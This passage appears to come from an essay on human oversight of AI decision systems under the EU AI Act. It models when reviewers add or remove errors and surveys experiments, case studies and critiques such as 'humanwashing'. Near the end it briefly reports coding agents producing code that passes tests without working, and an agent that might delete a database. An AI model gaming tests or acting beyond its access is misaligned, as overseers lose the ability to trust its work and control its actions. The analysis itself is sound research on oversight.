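A standard is supposed to supply the detail. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has formally accepted, the law presumes that it meets the matching requirement. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that write these standards, decided to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, hoping to have the set ready by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The draft on human oversight came out in August 2026, and the public had until 7 October to comment, according to the entry from DIN, the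 German standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). BSI, the British standards body, describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service (*AI trustworthiness framework*). That may leave a gap, because the deployer usually sets the reviewer's time limit, such as thirty seconds.

### When checking adds errors

Suppose a program gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of those errors, but she also spoils a share *f* of the correct decisions by changing them. For each decision she removes *he* errors on average and adds *f*(1 − *e*), so review helps only if

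*he* > *f*(1 − *e*).

Suppose a program at a benefits office decides 100 claims and gets five wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct decisions. She corrects 2.5 errors and introduces 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 new ones, so the total rises from 5 to 7.25.

Dividing both sides of the condition by *fe* gives *h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. The right side is the odds that the program is correct, here 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. The left side is only 10, because the reviewer is ten times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one, so the condition isn't met.

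| Change to the example | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4.75 | 7.25 |
| Reviewer catches 90% of errors | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| Reviewer spoils 2% of correct decisions | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Program errs in 10% of cases | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 (instead of 10) |
| Reviewer sees only the 20 most doubtful cases | 2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

Making the reviewer more vigilant hardly helps, because she would have to catch more than 95% of the errors before review reduced their total number. Review would reduce errors if she instead wrongly overrode fewer than about 2.6% of the correct decisions. An office might therefore do better to ask her for a reason before each override than to urge her to look harder.

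The same reviewer becomes useful if the program errs in more than about 9% of cases. She can also improve on a more accurate program if she reviews only its doubtful decisions. In the last row, the program marks its 20 most doubtful cases, which contain four of the five errors. The reviewer corrects two of those errors and spoils 5% of the other 16 decisions, which leaves 3.8 errors per 100. This works only if the program can identify its doubtful decisions, because she would never see the errors it makes with high confidence.

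The calculation treats all errors alike. If the program wrongly refuses claims and the reviewer wrongly approves them, the office may reasonably consider a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment. Her 2.5 corrections then count as 5, slightly more than the 4.75 errors she adds, so review is worthwhile. She may also give claimants someone to talk to, a benefit that error rates don't measure.

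### What reviewers do in experiments and in offices

Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight on the kind of decisions the act covers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used a generic AI that made discriminatory recommendations, and others used one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

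The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. If a reviewer rejects wrong and right recommendations equally often, *h* equals *f* and the condition above reduces to *e* > 50%, so the review helps only if the program is wrong more than half the time. The experiment compared whole systems, so it doesn't prove that *h* and *f* were equal for individual recommendations, but it gives no sign that the participants could tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

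The participants may have had little chance to notice discrimination, because, as with customers' ratings of couriers, it may show up only when someone compares many decisions. Their own biases also affected their choices, even when the AI was fair. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance, which an employer could supply, on when to override the AI.

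The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse.

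That last finding fits the fact that a more accurate program leaves a reviewer fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. Decisions can still improve as the software does, although Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Humanwashing* that better software may produce worse ones. Suppose a person is right in 80% of cases, an AI in 90%, and the two together in 86%. If a better AI is right in 95% of cases and the pair now reaches 89%, the pair's decisions have improved even though it has fallen further behind the AI. Vaccaro and her colleagues also found that people did considerably better with AI than without it, and a hospital or bank that must by law keep a person in charge will care more about that comparison.

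The meta-analysis covers experiments published up to June 2023, before most professionals had used a modern language model. Two later trials by Ethan Goh and colleagues had different results. In the first, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, 50 American doctors worked through diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. In the second, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 beat those without it by about 6.5 points and did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Doctors may have gained more from using GPT-4 in the second trial because managing a patient involves weighing several acceptable options. Both trials used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

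Experiments like these may overstate how often people intervene, because participants know someone is studying them. Polish employment offices offer a case from ordinary work. From 2014, a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on their records and answers to a questionnaire. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third received very little. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. They had little time, worried about how their superiors would react, and tended to regard the computer as objective. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, described the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015).

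As with the platform reviewers, the clerks' low override rate limits how much good they can have done, though it does not by itself show that they missed anything. If clerks change one profile in 100 and the program puts 5% of people in the wrong profile, the clerks correct at most one in five of its errors, and at least 80% remain. The clerks cannot have spoiled many correct profiles either, so their review had almost no effect, whatever the quality of the program.

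Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They used a program that scored each family's risk to help them decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the program show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They had probably noticed that some scores did not match what the caller had said or what the family's records showed. The Polish clerks also had access to the person in front of them, so information alone cannot explain the difference. The Allegheny staff had been making this kind of judgement since before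 the program arrived, while the Polish clerks were assigning people to categories that existed only because of the program.

### Green's objections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. Some banned fully automated decisions, while others required that officials keep their discretion or that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argued that people cannot do what these policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, reject good advice and bring in their own biases. Explanations and training have not reliably fixed these problems. Wilson and colleagues quote his claim that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

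Green also argued that the policies do harm even when reviewers try their best. An agency can defend a flawed program by pointing to the official who has the last word. If the program then harms someone, the agency can blame that official for not catching the mistake. The experiments on blame described in the previous section suggest that the public would often accept this.

His two objections support each other, because if reviewers could do the job, it would be fair to hold them responsible, and a flawed program would do less damage. But the first objection is an empirical claim about most settings, and the Allegheny staff are an exception. The second applies wherever nobody has checked whether the reviewers are effective, even if a reviewer happens to be good.

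Green wanted governments to replace reliance on the individual reviewer with *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process and would have to approve it before the agency could go ahead. The agency would have to estimate *e*, *h* and *f* before buying the program, and abandon the plan if they did not satisfy the condition above.

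Poland shows why this may be more effective than relying on clerks. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling system in 2018, after a complaint by the country's human rights commissioner, and the government abolished it the following year. The ruling concerned whether the rules on personal data belonged in a statute, not whether the profiles were accurate. Still, a single ruling led to the end of a system whose profiles thousands of clerks had been approving for four years. Under Green's proposal, the system would have been debated before any claimant was profiled.

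Green's proposed review before adoption would delay good programs as well as bad ones, and officials could turn it into another formality. Trial results may also no longer hold if the office later doubles everyone's caseload. Green wrote about governments, which answer to voters. A warehouse company has no voters, although works councils or unions could perhaps hold it to account.

The AI Act will require public bodies and some companies, including banks that use AI for credit scoring, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe their human oversight in the assessment. But they will not have to show that the oversight works or to get anyone's approval.

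### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use the term *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, for using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. They object partly to the word "loop". In a control loop, a sensor sends information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a person who is part of the loop can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, however, keeping someone in the loop only means keeping them informed. A company that says there is a human in the loop encourages customers to assume that the person has control, when that person may do little more than receive information.

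They propose asking of any such claim whether the person helps to train the system or is involved in actual decisions. If she is involved in decisions, they ask what effect she has and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. If she has no evident effect, they conclude, the claim is probably humanwashing.

The questions are good, and the doctor's signature on Cigna's denials would fail them. The conclusion is a little hasty, because a reviewer may be useful even if nobody has measured the benefit, and a manager who has never seen the research may sincerely believe that human review is a safeguard. *Humanwashing* is also a conceptual paper and does not try to count how many companies making such claims are misleading people.

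Humanwashing is most tempting where a nominal reviewer frees a company from legal duties. Article 22 of the GDPR creates that incentive, as the Uber cases showed, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act mostly avoids it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, so a bank cannot escape the duties by adding a clerk who approves each credit score. Companies may try to stretch the Act's exception for systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. But the exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, which rules out most programs that rank workers or applicants.

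### Making the job possible

Researchers who accept much of Green's evidence have replied that it mostly concerns badly designed oversight. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, summarised in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). She needs the means to intervene (*causal power*), enough knowledge to recognise a risk (*epistemic access*), control over her own attention and actions (*self-control*), and the motivation to do the job properly (*fitting intentions*).

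These conditions help explain what went wrong in the earlier cases. The platform reviewer with thirty seconds and a fraud score had causal power but no epistemic access. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road but wasn't watching it. The care coordinators at naviHealth could probably see that a patient needed more time, but the 1% target gave them a reason not to act. Article 26 covers authority, competence and training but does not explicitly address motives, so an employer could supply a well-trained overseer and still pay her for approving quickly.

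Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose to judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also argue that one person watching individual outputs is rarely enough. In their example, a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects its mistakes for each patient as they occur. Developers look for a decline in its accuracy over many scans and retrain it if necessary, and a compliance officer can insist that they do so. People in the latter two roles could notice a pattern of discrimination that the Joint Research Centre's recruiters could not see in single applications. The framework has not been tested as a remedy, and it brings the reply to Green quite close to his own proposal, since it moves much of the work from the individual to the organisation.

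There is less evidence on how overseers work in practice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports a study in which psychologists and computer scientists, in four groups of three, checked an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline marks, or on questions where they understood the AI's weaknesses. Both strategies resemble the last row of the table above, where the reviewer sees only doubtful cases. Some participants also preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. This preference might keep them motivated, but there is no reason to expect the AI's errors to be in those tests.

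The participants wanted to know exactly what their job was, to see how the AI reached its marks, to make a real contribution and to talk to other overseers. The researchers turned these wishes into twelve recommendations for the design of oversight software. The three-month study of university tutors, mentioned with Vasquez's boredom, then tested some of these recommendations in everyday work. Each week, each tutor reviewed at least five of the conversations that the course's 159 students had with an AI learning assistant. For the final weeks, the researchers changed the software in six ways.

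The tutors valued the filter that let them choose conversations and a feature for sharing examples with each other, which made the work less lonely. No change to the screen removed their doubt that the work mattered, probably because it hardly did, at least during the term, when the course used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software cannot give overseers a sense of purpose if their corrections do not visibly reach the system or the people it affects. The study measured how tutors experienced the job but not how many of the assistant's errors they found, so it cannot show that happier overseers do the job better.

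The same study draws on Kevin Baum and Johann Laux's distinction between taking part in a decision process and overseeing it. A person whose approval is required before anything can happen is part of the process that produces the decision. In their view, oversight requires someone outside that process who can correct it, and a person who approves decisions as a matter of routine provides none. Their definition is narrower than the act's, but it explains how a company can have a person approve every decision and still have no oversight.

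Software developers who use AI agents have more freedom to arrange the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, all experienced with agents that plan and write code by themselves. Besides reviewing the finished code, these developers set limits before giving the agent a task, worked out a plan with it, and watched it while it ran. A developer who denies an agent access to the customer database does not have to notice when the agent is about to delete the database. She has lowered *e* in the condition for review instead of trying to raise *h*.

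Reviewing the code afterwards was hard, and the developers took shortcuts. Some treated code as correct if it passed its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as oversight that is efficient rather than perfect, and cite research in which agents produced code that passed the tests but did not work. This shortcut can be sensible for a web page that is easy to fix, but reckless for a payment system. The risk is probably greater when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

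Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers chose heavy users at well-resourced firms because such users were likely to have the best practices, and they expect other people to find oversight harder. The developers also had advantages that have little to do with expertise. They gave the agent its task, could change its settings and could throw away its work without explaining themselves to anyone. An employment clerk who receives a profile from a ministry's program could do none of these things, even with a better screen.
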